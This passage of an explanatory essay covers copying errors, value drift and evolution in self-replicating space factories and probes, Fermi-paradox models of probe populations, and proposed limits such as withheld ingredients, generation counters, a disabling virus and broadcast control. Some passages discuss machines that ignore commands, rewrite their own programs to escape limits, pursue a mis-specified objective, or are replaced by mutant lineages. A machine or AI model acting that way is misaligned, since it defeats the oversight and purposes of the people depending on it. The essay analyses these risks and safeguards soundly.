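Ellery and Eiben appear to get their desired error rate by dividing the routine rate by a population of a million machines. This calculation leaves out the program's length, although they say the required rate depends on it. Engineers would need an error rate below about 6 × 10^−17 to expect fewer than one altered copy among the 1.6 million machines in the example.

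### Codes that repair errors

Error-correcting codes can achieve such error rates. Ellery considers these codes especially important for interstellar probes, where withholding supplies could not serve as a safeguard.

The simplest code is majority voting. The machine stores three copies of every bit and uses whichever value appears at least twice. The vote is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. If each copy has a probability p of being wrong, the probability of this is about 3p². At the routine rate of p = 10^−9, it is 3 × 10^−18. In the example, the chance of any altered copy among 1.6 million machines falls to about one in twenty.

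Voting triples the memory required, and Ellery and Eiben call it highly inefficient. In 1950, Richard Hamming published a method that needs less memory. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an online essay, he was using Bell Labs computers at weekends, when nobody was there to restart them after an error.

One of Hamming's codes adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7 and put the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The machine sets each check bit so that a particular group of positions contains an even number of ones:

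- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 6 flips, the groups for check bits 2 and 4 become odd and the group for check bit 1 stays even. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the error, and the machine flips that bit back. If two bits in the same block flip, the sum gives the wrong position and the repair adds a third error. Double flips are rare enough that the code protects the program nearly as well as triple voting does, with a little over half the memory.

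Both methods work badly if one event damages several neighbouring bits, as a radiation strike might. Reed-Solomon codes handle such bursts better. They group bits into symbols and treat the symbols as points on a curve, which in the simplest case is a straight line determined by two points. If a machine stores four points from the line and one becomes corrupted, the other three still line up, and no other line passes through three of the four. The machine can identify the wrong point and restore it.

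A Reed–Solomon error-correcting code used on spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 eight-bit symbols of data, which increases the memory needed by about 14%. It can repair up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in a block of 255. A burst that corrupts all eight bits of a symbol counts as only one error.

Engineers can also nest one code inside another. The spacecraft standard that Ellery and Eiben describe combines a Reed-Solomon code with a convolutional code, which adds check bits continuously as it processes the data. The convolutional code corrects most scattered errors. When it fails, it tends to leave a burst of errors, which the Reed-Solomon code can repair.

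Ellery and Eiben point out that nesting can make the error rate as low as designers like, but it uses more memory. Memory use rises slowly compared with the fall in the error rate. With majority voting at the routine rate, three copies of each bit give an error rate of 3 × 10^−18, five give 10^−26, and seven give about 3.5 × 10^−35. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies along with several layers of other codes.

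### Throwing bad copies away

A machine that can detect an error in a copy can copy the program again instead of repairing it. It can detect errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the bits in a program, which almost any alteration will change. Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum built into the replication program that stops all further construction if the number is wrong.

Suppose the checksum in the example misses one altered copy in a million. The chance that it misses any of the 16 altered copies is then about one in 60,000. It would miss about three of the 2.8 million altered copies in the larger population. A 64-bit checksum would miss only roughly one random alteration in 18 billion billion.

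The factory should run this check before it starts building, because recopying a program takes far fewer resources than scrapping a finished factory. It should also check the program in pieces. At the routine error rate of 10^−9 per bit, a factory that discarded every imperfect copy would need about 22,000 attempts to get a good one. If it divided the program into 10,000 blocks of a million bits, only about ten blocks would contain an error, and it could recopy only those.

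A factory that compares each copy only with its parent's program will miss errors that arose in the parent before copying. Bits can flip in memory during the months or years between copyings, and if the parent then copies the changed program perfectly, the two programs will match. A checksum of the seed's program, handed down unchanged, would reveal the error. Engineers who wanted to improve the program would then need a secure way to replace the checksum too.

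### When an error becomes evolution

Evolution requires more than an altered program. Freitas and Merkle cite three conditions: the machines must multiply, offspring must resemble their parents, and the resemblance must sometimes be inexact. For selection to act, the inherited differences must also affect replication or survival.

Most altered copies would probably fail at least one of these tests. An error in an unused part of a map changes nothing, and an error in the furnace instructions may leave a factory that can't make metal. Even an altered factory that works and replicates normally will not take over the population unless it outcompetes the others. Suppose, for illustration, that one error in 100 leaves a working factory that behaves differently, and that one in 100 of those factories replicates faster than normal. We would then expect 0.0016 of 16 altered copies to have an advantage,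 but 280 of 2.8 million. The true fractions for a space factory are unknown.

A factory with no replication advantage can still do harm. If an error makes it produce water instead of oxygen without affecting replication, its descendants will inherit the change but remain a roughly constant share of the population. This value drift without selection would be a serious problem for settlers who depended on those factories.

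### Do engineered machines break before they evolve?

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler argues that evolution is harder to achieve than replication. In a summary quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he says that a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates small, uncoordinated changes to its structure and stays competitive after each one. Organisms have to meet this condition, but designed machines generally don't. Freitas and Merkle quote his conclusion that building a replicator capable of evolving would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

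Organisms can tolerate frequent copying errors. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* estimates that a human cell gains six or seven new mutations each time it divides. By the fidelity formula, only about one division in 600 would then give an exact copy, yet people usually survive. By contrast, few engineers would expect a chemical plant to work if its drawings contained several random changes.

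Some design changes only work if they are made together. A factory that needs wider pipes, for example, also needs wider valves, fittings and supports, and changing only one of them causes a leak. A human designer can make all the changes on the drawing, but if ten separate copying errors are necessary and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of getting all ten together is one in 10^60.

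Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* replies that evolution acts on the description of the machine, not on its body. A compressed description might specify the pipe size once and calculate everything else from it, so changing one bit would widen all the plumbing consistently. This is a good objection, because programmers often store a value once to avoid inconsistencies. Freitas and Merkle suggest using a blueprint, which lists the parts, instead of a recipe for building the machine, because small changes to a recipe can have large but workable effects. A blueprint would be safer in this respect but probably longer, so copying errors could occur in more places.

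Drexler's argument is also weakest when applied to the machine's values. A number that divides a factory's effort between oxygen and replication can change without causing any mechanical fault, and if the change favours replication, it may also spread. One commenter on the Futurismic article complained that people count an organism as working if it survives and reproduces, but expect a machine to do its job perfectly. The organism's standard is the relevant one for evolution, so a factory that makes no oxygen can still be an excellent replicator, even though it is broken as far as the settlers are concerned.

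### Evidence from Avida

Ellery and Eiben cite an experiment in Avida, a system of self-copying programs like Tierra. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) generated three billion random programs of 8, 15 or 30 instructions and found 170 that could replicate. They then let each of these evolve for 1,000 generations in a population of 3,600, and repeated this ten times.

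Most of the replicators more than doubled their fitness, mainly by copying themselves faster. About 3% did not, and LaBar and colleagues called these "evolutionarily sterile". In a second test, they rewarded the 58 replicators that were 15 instructions long for performing logical operations. All 58 evolved the ability to perform at least one operation in at least one run. The standard hand-written replicator did worst, evolving new abilities in only one run out of ten.

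Ellery and Eiben conclude from this that self-replication doesn't guarantee the ability to evolve, and suggest designing machines in which every mutation prevents further replication. The experiment supports them less than they imply, because about 97% of the replicators evolved readily, and "sterile" meant only that fitness had less than doubled. LaBar and colleagues discuss a replicator for which every mutation is lethal, but only as a theoretical possibility. The hand-written program did poorly, which fits Drexler's argument, but it is only one program.

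Avida is also very different from a space factory. Its programs had at most 30 instructions at the start, and the experimenters changed an instruction in about one copy in ten, 10,000 times the rate of altered copies in the example above. The experiment shows that simple replicators usually evolve when errors are common, but not what would happen to a long program that a machine checks each time it is copied.

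A checksum could provide the fragility that Ellery and Eiben want, whether or not the underlying design is fragile. Even a harmless change would cause a checksum mismatch and stop the machine from replicating.

A project of fixed size can avoid divergence caused by random, independent errors in the stored program. With five-way voting at the routine error rate, the chance of even one altered program among Freitas's 18 billion Martian factories would be about two in a million. Ellery and Eiben conclude that evolutionary divergence in a growing population appears inevitable, so they want a replication counter as well as codes. They are right if the population can grow without limit, because even a tiny error rate will eventually produce an altered copy. The other ways in which a factory can go wrong are harder to calculate.

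### Errors in the hardware

A factory can pass on a defect even if it copies its program perfectly, and a checksum of the program would not detect it. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, who imagines a faulty robot arm that tends to build arms with the same fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, compares such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA.

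Unlike bits, which are either right or wrong, physical parts can be slightly wrong, and these errors can build up over generations. Suppose each factory makes its offspring's measuring gauge 1% longer than its own. After thirteen generations, the gauge is 14% too long. A factory that measured its offspring only against itself would never detect the accumulated error.

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* suggests checking against something in nature that doesn't change. The metre, for instance, is defined by the speed of light, so a factory could calibrate a new gauge with light instead of an old gauge. This would stop errors from accumulating across generations, although the factory would still have to build a sound instrument to make the measurement.

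Hardware faults can also affect values. In Ellery and Eiben's printed neural networks, the weights are physical components. If a parent's test equipment reads 10% too high, the parent could tune all its offspring's networks wrongly, and the offspring could do the same to their own. If this inherited fault affected the network that ranks oxygen against stored power, the machines' values would drift even though no bit of the stored program had changed.

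### Who checks the checker?

The equipment that checks and repairs a program can fail too. In majority voting among three copies, a broken voter can give the wrong answer even when all the copies are right. A second voter could check the first, but it would also need checking.

Von Neumann showed in the 1950s that this regress need not be fatal. His method uses groups of unreliable components and voters in place of single ones. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives a simplified formula in which each level of voting turns a failure rate ε into cε², where c is a constant. After k levels, the failure rate is

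(1/c)(cε)^(2^k)

If c is 3 and one component in 100 fails, one level reduces the failure rate to 3 in 10,000. Two levels reduce it to about 3 in 10 million, and three to about 2 in 10 trillion. But if cε is greater than one, where ε is the component failure rate, every extra level increases the failure rate. The components therefore have to be fairly reliable to begin with, and the factory must keep making them that reliable.

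The formula also assumes that components fail independently. The essay describes a 2005 study by Sterpone and Violante of triple voting on a type of reprogrammable chip. They found that up to 13% of radiation-induced errors could escape the protection, because radiation could alter the memory that defined the chip's circuits, including the voting circuits.

A similar weakness could invalidate the earlier calculation. If 13% of errors got past the voters at the routine error rate of 10^−9, nearly three-quarters of all copies would contain at least one error, compared with three in 100 million under ideal voting. The 13% applies to one kind of chip, not to stored programs in general, but it shows why designers can't rely on 3p² without testing the whole system. A separate checksum would catch most of the errors, unless the same fault had disabled it too.

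A factory shouldn't rely only on its own checks of its program, because if an error makes its checker accept everything, it will pass all its own tests. The parent factory could test the checker before switching the new factory on, by giving it a deliberately damaged program to reject, and neighbouring factories could repeat the test later.

### Errors in the original program

Perfect copying and checking can't correct a mistake that people put into the seed. If the seed's program rewards a high reading on the flow meter rather than the flow itself, every copy will inherit that objective, every checksum will be correct, and every vote will be unanimous.

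More copies of the same program don't help with this kind of mistake. Ellery and Eiben base their suggestion of five copies on the Space Shuttle's five computers, but according to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem*, only four of those voted together. The fifth was a backup with independently developed software, so it could guard against a programming mistake that the other four shared. A factory could likewise carry a second control program, written by a different team, that measures the oxygen in the tank directly and raises an alarm when the two programs disagree. But if both teams were given the same mistaken objective, the programs would agree and would not raise the alarm.

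Strong protection can also make a mistake in the original program harder to fix. If the factory restores that program whenever it finds a difference, it will undo the settlers' correction along with any random damage. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine probes whose programming comes from a single decision-maker and then never changes, which would make it extremely important to get that first decision right. To allow later corrections, designers would have to let authorised people replace both the program and the checksum, and protect that ability as carefully as the program.

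## Models of spreading probe populations and the absence of visible probes

Nobody has found self-replicating machines launched by another civilisation, and researchers have argued since the 1970s about what that means. A few have modelled how errors might stop a population of probes or turn it into something else. If a civilisation had launched such machines millions of years ago, their fate might show whether a purpose can survive being copied thousands of times.

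### Tipler's argument

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart asked why there are no extraterrestrials on Earth. Ellery summarises four possible explanations: interstellar travel is impossible, extraterrestrials choose not to explore, they haven't had time to get here, or they came long ago. Hart found none of these convincing and concluded that we are alone. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread throughout the Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), and Hart's upper limit was two million years.

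Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, made the argument stronger by replacing colonists with self-replicating probes:

1. A civilisation that wants to explore or make contact builds a few probes.
2. Each probe flies to another star, mines the material there, builds copies and sends them on.
3. The copies cost the civilisation nothing, and they reach every star in about 300 million years.
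4. There are no such probes in the solar system.
5. Therefore nobody else in the Galaxy has reached this level of technology.

In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), Tipler says that the builders need to pay only for enough probes to ensure that one copies itself in another solar system. The astronomer Frank Drake thought even this would be too expensive. In Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters from March 1982, he calculated that launching one probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Tipler replied that a probe travelling at 30 kilometres per second would cost only $3 billion to $30 billion. At that speed, crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years would take a billion years, less than a quarter of the Earth's age.

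The argument also assumes that the probes keep replicating for a very long time. Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce enough probes for the whole Galaxy. But he assumes that each trip between stars takes about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Each generation would therefore travel 10 light-years, and 24 generations would travel 240. Crossing the Galaxy would take about 10,000 generations.

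Probes would still arrive here if the parts of their program that control replication and travel kept working, even if they no longer collected scientific data. The absence of probes is therefore no evidence that drift has corrupted their other goals.

### Would careful civilisations refrain?

In one of the letters, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford warned that cosmic rays would alter the machines and might "change their motivations". The machines could compete with their makers for raw materials, or even return to attack them. He expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light-years) of home.

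According to Centauri Dreams, Carl Sagan and William Newman assumed in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983) that probes would replicate much faster than Tipler had supposed and would soon consume a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials. They argued that any civilisation able to build such probes would see that doing so was suicidal, so the absence of probes suggests that civilisations chose not to build them. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, lists copying errors with unforeseen consequences among their reasons. Sagan and Newman also objected that Tipler treated humanity as unique, contrary to the Copernican principle that there is nothing special about our place in the universe.

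The standard answer, which goes back to Hart, is that an explanation based on civilisations' choices must cover all civilisations at all times. Forgan adds that such an explanation must also cover everyone within each civilisation, because a small group could eventually launch probes in defiance of the rest. The astronomer David Kipping extends the problem to other galaxies. His model, described in Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, uses how often intelligence arises, how fast its probes spread and a starting time.

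This problem for Sagan and Newman grows with the number of civilisations. Suppose each has a 99% chance of refraining for ever from building self-replicating probes, independently of the others. The probability that all of them refrain is then about 90% for ten civilisations, but only one in 23,000 for a thousand. Restraint is therefore a poor explanation in the crowded Galaxy that Sagan favoured, though a reasonable one if the Galaxy is nearly empty. It could still be part of the answer. Ellery's *The prospect of von Neumann probes* summarises a paper in which Niklas Döbler suggests that different explanations may apply to different civilisations.

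Ellery, once a "staunch Saganite", now sides with Tipler. He argues against Sagan from the Copernican principle that, because people are developing self-replicating machines, any other technological species would do the same. But people haven't finished one, and a species that developed one could still limit its replication. Ellery himself wants to limit the number of generations. If alien engineers chose a limit of 24, which he considers enough for the Galaxy, probes making 10-light-year hops would stop 240 light-years from home, and we would probably never see them.

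### Probes that build worse probes

Axel Kowald, a researcher on ageing, argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that the probes break down. He starts from living cells, where structures called ribosomes make proteins and are partly made of proteins themselves, so inaccurate ribosomes make the next ones less accurate. If the first ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate levels off. Otherwise it rises until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

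A probe's tools likewise make the next probe's tools. Kowald assumes that each generation works 5% less well than the one before, so that after n generations performance has fallen to

S(n) = 0.95^n

and that the time needed to replicate, in years, is

T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

Replication takes 500 years for the first generation. This time grows without limit as performance falls towards 10%, and below that the probes can't replicate. Stars are five light-years apart and the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, so each trip also takes 500 years.

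The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. By Kowald's formula, the 44th generation takes about 91,000 years to replicate. Performance falls below the threshold in the 45th generation, and the probes never get past 225 light-years. Without the deterioration, they would have reached that distance in 45,000 years.

In Kowald's model, manufacturing errors remove probes from nearly all of the Galaxy, but the software does not change. If his explanation is right, a probe population can die out without any change to its original program.

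The model's weakness is that collapse follows from its assumptions, since any constant loss per generation eventually brings performance below 10%. Kowald accepts that designers could avoid an error catastrophe, as cells do, but argues that they wouldn't want to, because quality control slows replication and results from distant stars would arrive long after the engineers were dead. This explanation has to hold for every civilisation, and a more patient one would not need perfect probes. If the loss were 0.01% per generation instead of 5%, the probes would travel 100,000 light-years in a little over 60 million years by the same formulas. Even if the extra checking made replication ten times slower, they would need only about 540 million years.

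In the model, all probes in a generation are also equally flawed. If some were better made, they would replicate sooner and travel further, and selection would counteract the decline.

### Probes that eat probes

In another letter in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that machines would eventually cannibalise one another, because a finished machine is a richer source of materials than rock. Forgan credits a 2005 version of the idea to Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand, and tests whether mutant predators could reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we see none.

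He simulates 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the Galaxy, with probes travelling between neighbouring stars. R is the number of original probes at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Apart from arrivals and departures, the numbers change per million years as follows:

dR/dt = 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

dP/dt = PR − P

The original probes multiply towards a local limit of 20,000. The predators multiply only by consuming original probes and die off without them. Forgan places 1,800 original probes and 1,000 predators at one star and lets both spread.

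In Forgan's model, the populations of original probes and predators rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years, then settle. At a single isolated star, the equilibrium is 1,000 original probes and about 430 predators. Predation keeps the number of original probes 95% below what the star could support, but more than a thousand machines remain. Forgan also varied the growth rate, the number of probes each star could support and the traffic between stars. The original probes survived every time, and he calls predation "weak at best" as an explanation for the absence of visible probes.

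Forgan's simulation contains predators from the start, so it shows what happens after a mutation and not how likely one is. It also makes predators depend entirely on their prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is unrealistic, because a mutant could probably still mine asteroids. With x original probes and y mutants, their example is

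dx/dt = x − 0.5xy − 0.01x

dy/dt = 0.1xy − 0.2y + 0.95y + 0.01x

The term 0.95y is the mutants' growth from ordinary materials, and 0.01x is the rate at which original probes mutate. The original probes decline whenever y is above 1.98. The mutants don't need them for food, so y keeps growing and the original probes die out, even if the mutation occurs only once.

Predation lowers the number of probes in Forgan's model, but in the model of Chen and colleagues it eliminates the original probes and leaves the Galaxy full of mutants. The second result is more worrying for anyone who wants machines to keep their purpose, because the population could lose its original values completely and still look just as healthy from a distance. However, Chen and colleagues chose their rates for illustration, and error-correcting codes could make the first mutation extremely unlikely.

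Their model also leaves out distance. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) argues that predators could never wipe out probes that are spreading outwards at top speed, because the predators start later, fly no faster and also have to stop to replicate. This protects the original probes only as long as they have new stars to reach, so it would not protect factories confined to Mars.

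Chen and colleagues advise designers not to make probes shut down when they stop recognising the originals as their own kind. They argue that linking recognition to feeding could produce mutants that eat only original probes, which would slow the total population's growth. They describe a takeover by fast-growing mutants as the behaviour designers want. That makes sense if the only aim is to spread, but settlers who needed oxygen would want the mutants to stop.

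### A race for new stars

Selection can also change which values dominate when there are no predators. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson considers a wave of colonisation in which "seeds" grow into colonies around stars and each colony launches more seeds. If nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, the first to arrive gets it. Only the colonists who sustain the highest average speed then stay near the front. Hanson uses this to predict how long these colonists spend at each star, how many seeds they launch, and how fast and far the seeds fly.

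A small difference in behaviour is enough to determine which probes lead the expansion. Suppose two lines of probes make five-light-year hops that take 500 years each. One spends 500 years at every star building seeds, while the other does the same and then spends 100 more years building habitats. After a million years, the first has travelled 5,000 light-years and the second about 4,550. Every probe at the front now belongs to the line that builds no habitats, although no probe's program has changed. That line has also turned materials that could have become habitats into seeds, which is the waste that Hanson's title refers to.

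The race depends on competition. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says our descendants' mix of behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Probes that all ran the same program and respected one another's claims would not need to race. But they would have to keep that program intact, because a single lineage that stopped respecting the claims could overtake the others.

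On the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman asks how much would be lost in Hanson's race. He imagines "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, competing with "Locusts", who want only to expand. He argues that patient Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast as Locusts by settling the stars first and creating the happy lives later. In the example above, if they needed one extra year at each star, they would be five light-years behind after a million years.

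This is a good answer for agents whose values are already stable. For machines, it creates the same problem as the switch in Freitas's plan for Mars, because a probe that lost its instructions for the later stage would look normal until it was time to build habitats. If carrying the instructions slowed replication even slightly, selection would favour the probes that had lost them. The Eudaimonians would also have to save what they would need later, which might put them further behind.

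### What an empty sky can tell us

Searches for probes have covered little of the solar system. In the early 1980s, Freitas looked near the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where a spacecraft can stay with little fuel, and found nothing. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and found no sign of a probe. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre. Ellery notes that finding human-sized objects on the roughly 10,000 candidate carbon-rich asteroids would require ten-centimetre resolution, and he admits that existing maps of the solar system can't rule out probes. But he thinks a self-replicating probe would be hard to hide, and he suggests searching asteroids for unusual clay deposits left by mining.

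In April 2026, Centauri Dreams described AI models that have identified debris from human missions in pictures of the Moon, and suggested that they might also find alien artefacts. Finding none would be only weak evidence against small or buried probes there, or against probes elsewhere in the solar system.

In other explanations, probes never started spreading. Marinko suspects that the Galaxy is quiet because replication is harder than people assume. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has discussed whether events such as gamma-ray bursts could have repeatedly set life back, so that other civilisations have had no more time to develop than we have. Forgan doubts this, because no known event of this kind affects the whole Galaxy at once.

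An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The absence of probes fails this test for the stability of values, as these cases show:

| What happened | Were the values stable? | What we would expect near the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody built probes, or every builder refrained | Nobody tested them | No probes |
| Manufacturing errors stopped replication | Yes, in Kowald's model | No probes, unless the builders lived nearby |
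| Designers limited the spread and the limits worked | Yes, at least for the limits | No probes beyond the limit |
| Copying errors made the probes sterile | No | No probes far from the builders |
| The original probes filled the Galaxy | Yes | Probes |
| Mutants replaced the original probes | No | Probes |

Small or dormant probes could make the last two cases look like the others. The lack of visible probes is evidence against highly conspicuous machines that have spread everywhere. Freitas similarly wrote in 1983 that current observations could at best exclude civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology". But such machines could be following either their original program or a mutated one.

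Even finding a probe might not show us whether its program had changed, because we would have no original to compare it with. Two probes from distant branches of the same family would be much more useful. If their programs still matched after being copied separately thousands of times, that would be strong evidence that a program can survive copying unchanged, though we would still need to work out whether it did what its designers wanted.

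## Proposed limits on replication, technical and legal

People could limit how far their machines replicate. A limit on numbers caps how many machines can inherit a fault, though it doesn't correct a machine's values. Some limits also give people a way to stop the machines. Ellery and Eiben propose using several limits at once, modelled on the layered air defence that the Royal Navy adopted after hard lessons in the Falklands War.

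### Withholding an ingredient

Ellery and Eiben's lunar factory needs ordinary salt, which must be shipped from Earth because the Moon has very little sodium or chlorine. The factory turns the salt into reagents for many of its chemical processes. Without salt, it can't make clear glass, silicone plastics or one of its two kinds of motor magnet, and it can't renew the electrolyte it uses to extract metals. People on Earth could therefore stop replication by stopping the shipments.

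A second switch would be control over the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the factory also needs. Ellery and Eiben would mine these from asteroid metal at the lunar south pole and supply them from there. Without them, the factory would lose its other kind of magnet, its tool steel and the cathodes of the vacuum tubes in its computers.

These limits don't depend on the machines' programs. A copying error might make a factory ignore commands, but it can't create sodium. If, when the shipments stop, each factory has just enough salt in reserve to build one more, the population can at most double. The chemistry recycles some of its reagents, so existing factories could probably keep working for a while, which matters if people depend on what they make.

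However, the Moon does have a little salt. Suppose, for illustration, that chlorine makes up 20 parts per million of the soil and 0.1% of the factory. By the NASA team's formula, the factory would need about 54 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of itself, not much more than the 45 the team expected its own design to process. Extracting the chlorine would require new machinery, which a copying error is very unlikely to produce, but an operator who wanted to evade the limit might manage it, and so might a machine that could redesign itself. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt switch would not be possible on Mars, presumably because Mars has salt.

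Designers could instead choose an ingredient that doesn't occur in nature. Freitas and Merkle describe guidelines for molecular machines that they helped the Foresight Institute draft in 1999 and 2000, which recommend making replicators depend on such artificial "vitamins". For a Martian factory, the vitamin could be a sealed control chip made only on Earth. Marinko considers the difficulty of making chips a major obstacle to self-replication, but here it would help keep the factory dependent on Earth. This kind of control weakens as a system makes more of its own parts. In the plan of Metzger and colleagues, people could halt growth by withholding electronics only until the sixth generation, when lunar industry makes all its own.

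Whether such imports are practical depends on the size of the project. One-gram parts for 1.6 million factories would weigh 1.6 tons in total, which a single rocket could carry, but the same parts for Freitas's 18 billion Martian factories would weigh 18,000 tons. Ellery and Eiben also warn that central supply points become traffic bottlenecks as the population grows.

### Building everything in one place

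Central manufacture is the strictest limit that Ellery and Eiben consider. In EvoSphere, the robots' programs can recombine freely, but only one site can turn a program into a robot. Closing that site stops all reproduction and evolution. Existing robots keep working, so people would have to deal with any faulty ones separately.

Central manufacture gives up the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive. A central factory that makes two machines a year will have made 26 after thirteen years. If every machine made two offspring a year, there would be 1.6 million by then. Ellery and Eiben reject central manufacture as impractical for this reason. It suits smaller projects better, such as NASA's asteroid swarm, in which Sterritt and colleagues expect a factory ship to build replacements for lost spacecraft.

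Geometry offers a less severe limit. If factories can build only on adjacent ground, those in the middle soon run out of room and only those at the edge can replicate. Freitas and Merkle quote a square layout in which the population after n cycles is

2n² − 6n + 8

After thirteen cycles there are 268 factories, compared with 8,192 if the population doubled each time. Designers could impose this limit by leaving out any vehicle that can carry a seed to a new site. The limit would make Freitas's Martian project hopeless from a single seed, since covering the planet would take about 95,000 cycles, but people could start from many sites. The limit fails if a mining robot that hauls soil also carries the parts of a seed past the edge.

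### Counting generations

Ellery proposes a replication counter based on telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, the caps lose 50 to 200 units of DNA at each division. When they become too short, the cell stops dividing, typically after about 50 divisions.

In his design, the factory stores its program in magnetic core memory, in which each bit is a small ring that holds its magnetisation without power. A row of blank memory cells, the tail, leads into the program. The number of cells in the tail is the number of generations still allowed. Each cycle runs as follows:

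1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring it will make, normally two.
3. The parent builds blank memory for an offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies the program into that memory.

Suppose the seed starts with a tail of 13 cells. It removes one and makes two offspring, so there are three machines with 12 cells each. After 13 cycles there are 3^13, or 1,594,323, machines, and none has a cell left. If the offspring's tails got shorter but the seed's did not, the seed could replicate for ever.

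Exploring the Galaxy would require a tail of 24 cells. Ellery's formula and the one in *Are self replicating machines feasible* both give a limit of about 282 billion machines for that length, although he prints 424 billion.

Ellery prefers removing a cell to changing a stored number because a physical change is more robust. Radiation can flip a bit, but it is very unlikely to reattach a missing part. The counter would also end growth without a command, which Freitas's plan for Mars has no way to do. The limit would be rather crude, since each extra cell triples the population. Mars has room for 18 billion factories, but a tail of 21 cells would give 10.5 billion and a tail of 22 would give 31 billion.

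Once their counters run out, factories also cannot replace others that wear out. If 1% of the Martian factories failed beyond repair each year, fewer than 4% would be left after the 330 years that Freitas allows for making oxygen. Designers could leave every factory one unused cell for replacements, but the population could then triple. It might be safer for people to supply new tails when they are needed, though this would require contact with the fleet.

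Ellery worries that the second counter could stick, in which case a factory would go on making offspring without removing any more cells from its tail. In the example above, each surplus offspring of the seed would have 12 cells and could found a family of 531,441 machines. The tail would still limit the number of generations, but not the total number of machines. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells escape the normal limits on division.

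Designers could avoid the second counter by allowing one offspring per cycle. Ellery says his design would be reliable in that case, but he favours two because the population then reaches its limit in fewer generations. However, fewer generations may not take less time. If a factory builds one copy at a time and each takes a year, 13 generations of two offspring take 26 years, while 21 generations of one offspring produce at least as many machines in 21 years. The simpler design would then be faster as well as safer, although some machines would be 21 generations removed from the seed.

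The counter could also fail in a way that resembles cancer. Between 85% and 90% of human tumours make active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Ellery's factory builds the tails of its offspring, so it already has the equipment to make them too long. If an error in its program fixed every new tail at 13 cells, its descendants would never run out of cells in their tails. Error-correcting codes could make such an error rare, but they would not stop a machine from deliberately rewriting its program.

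Core memory is also bulky. Ellery puts its density in the 1960s at about a million bits per cubic metre, so a program of ten billion bits would fill 10,000 cubic metres. He also suggests recording the program permanently by threading wires through or around the rings, which would take 4,000 cubic metres. He thinks modern manufacturing might reduce these volumes but calls this conjectural. Designers could use core memory for the tail alone and store the program in something denser, but they would have to ensure that a factory couldn't copy the program without using the tail.

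### A program that disables the factory

In case the second counter sticks, Ellery proposes that the designers store a computer virus in the factory's memory. The virus would activate if the factory began a third offspring in one cycle, and would attack the stored weights from which the factory prints its neural networks.

He first considers setting all the weights to zero, so that the factory prints circuits with no working connections. But thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on electronic parts and might reconnect the circuits unpredictably. He therefore prefers to replace the weights with those of a network that can only output its own weights. A network can learn to do this by adjusting its weights until its outputs match them, and it gets worse at other tasks as it improves at this one. The factory could still print circuits, but they would be useless for building anything.

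The virus also has to count offspring to detect a third. If the same fault disabled both the second counter and the trigger, the virus would not activate. A false alarm could be just as serious because it would disable a healthy factory, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the virus could disable every factory. If settlers needed those factories for oxygen, this safeguard could be more dangerous to them than a few surplus machines.

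### Instructions from outside

The designs so far all put a complete program in every factory. Freitas and Merkle describe an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which a central computer holds the plans and transmits instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor carries out the latest instruction and stores no plan of what it is building. A living cell works similarly. Its nucleus holds the DNA and sends messages to up to ten million ribosomes, which use them to make proteins.

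Broadcasting the plans removes most of the problem of copying errors, because a constructor's offspring inherit no plans. People could guard and check one central program far more thoroughly than 18 billion copies. They could also change the constructors' task by changing the broadcast. A constructor that lost the signal would stop, which is why Freitas and Merkle call the architecture "inherently safe".

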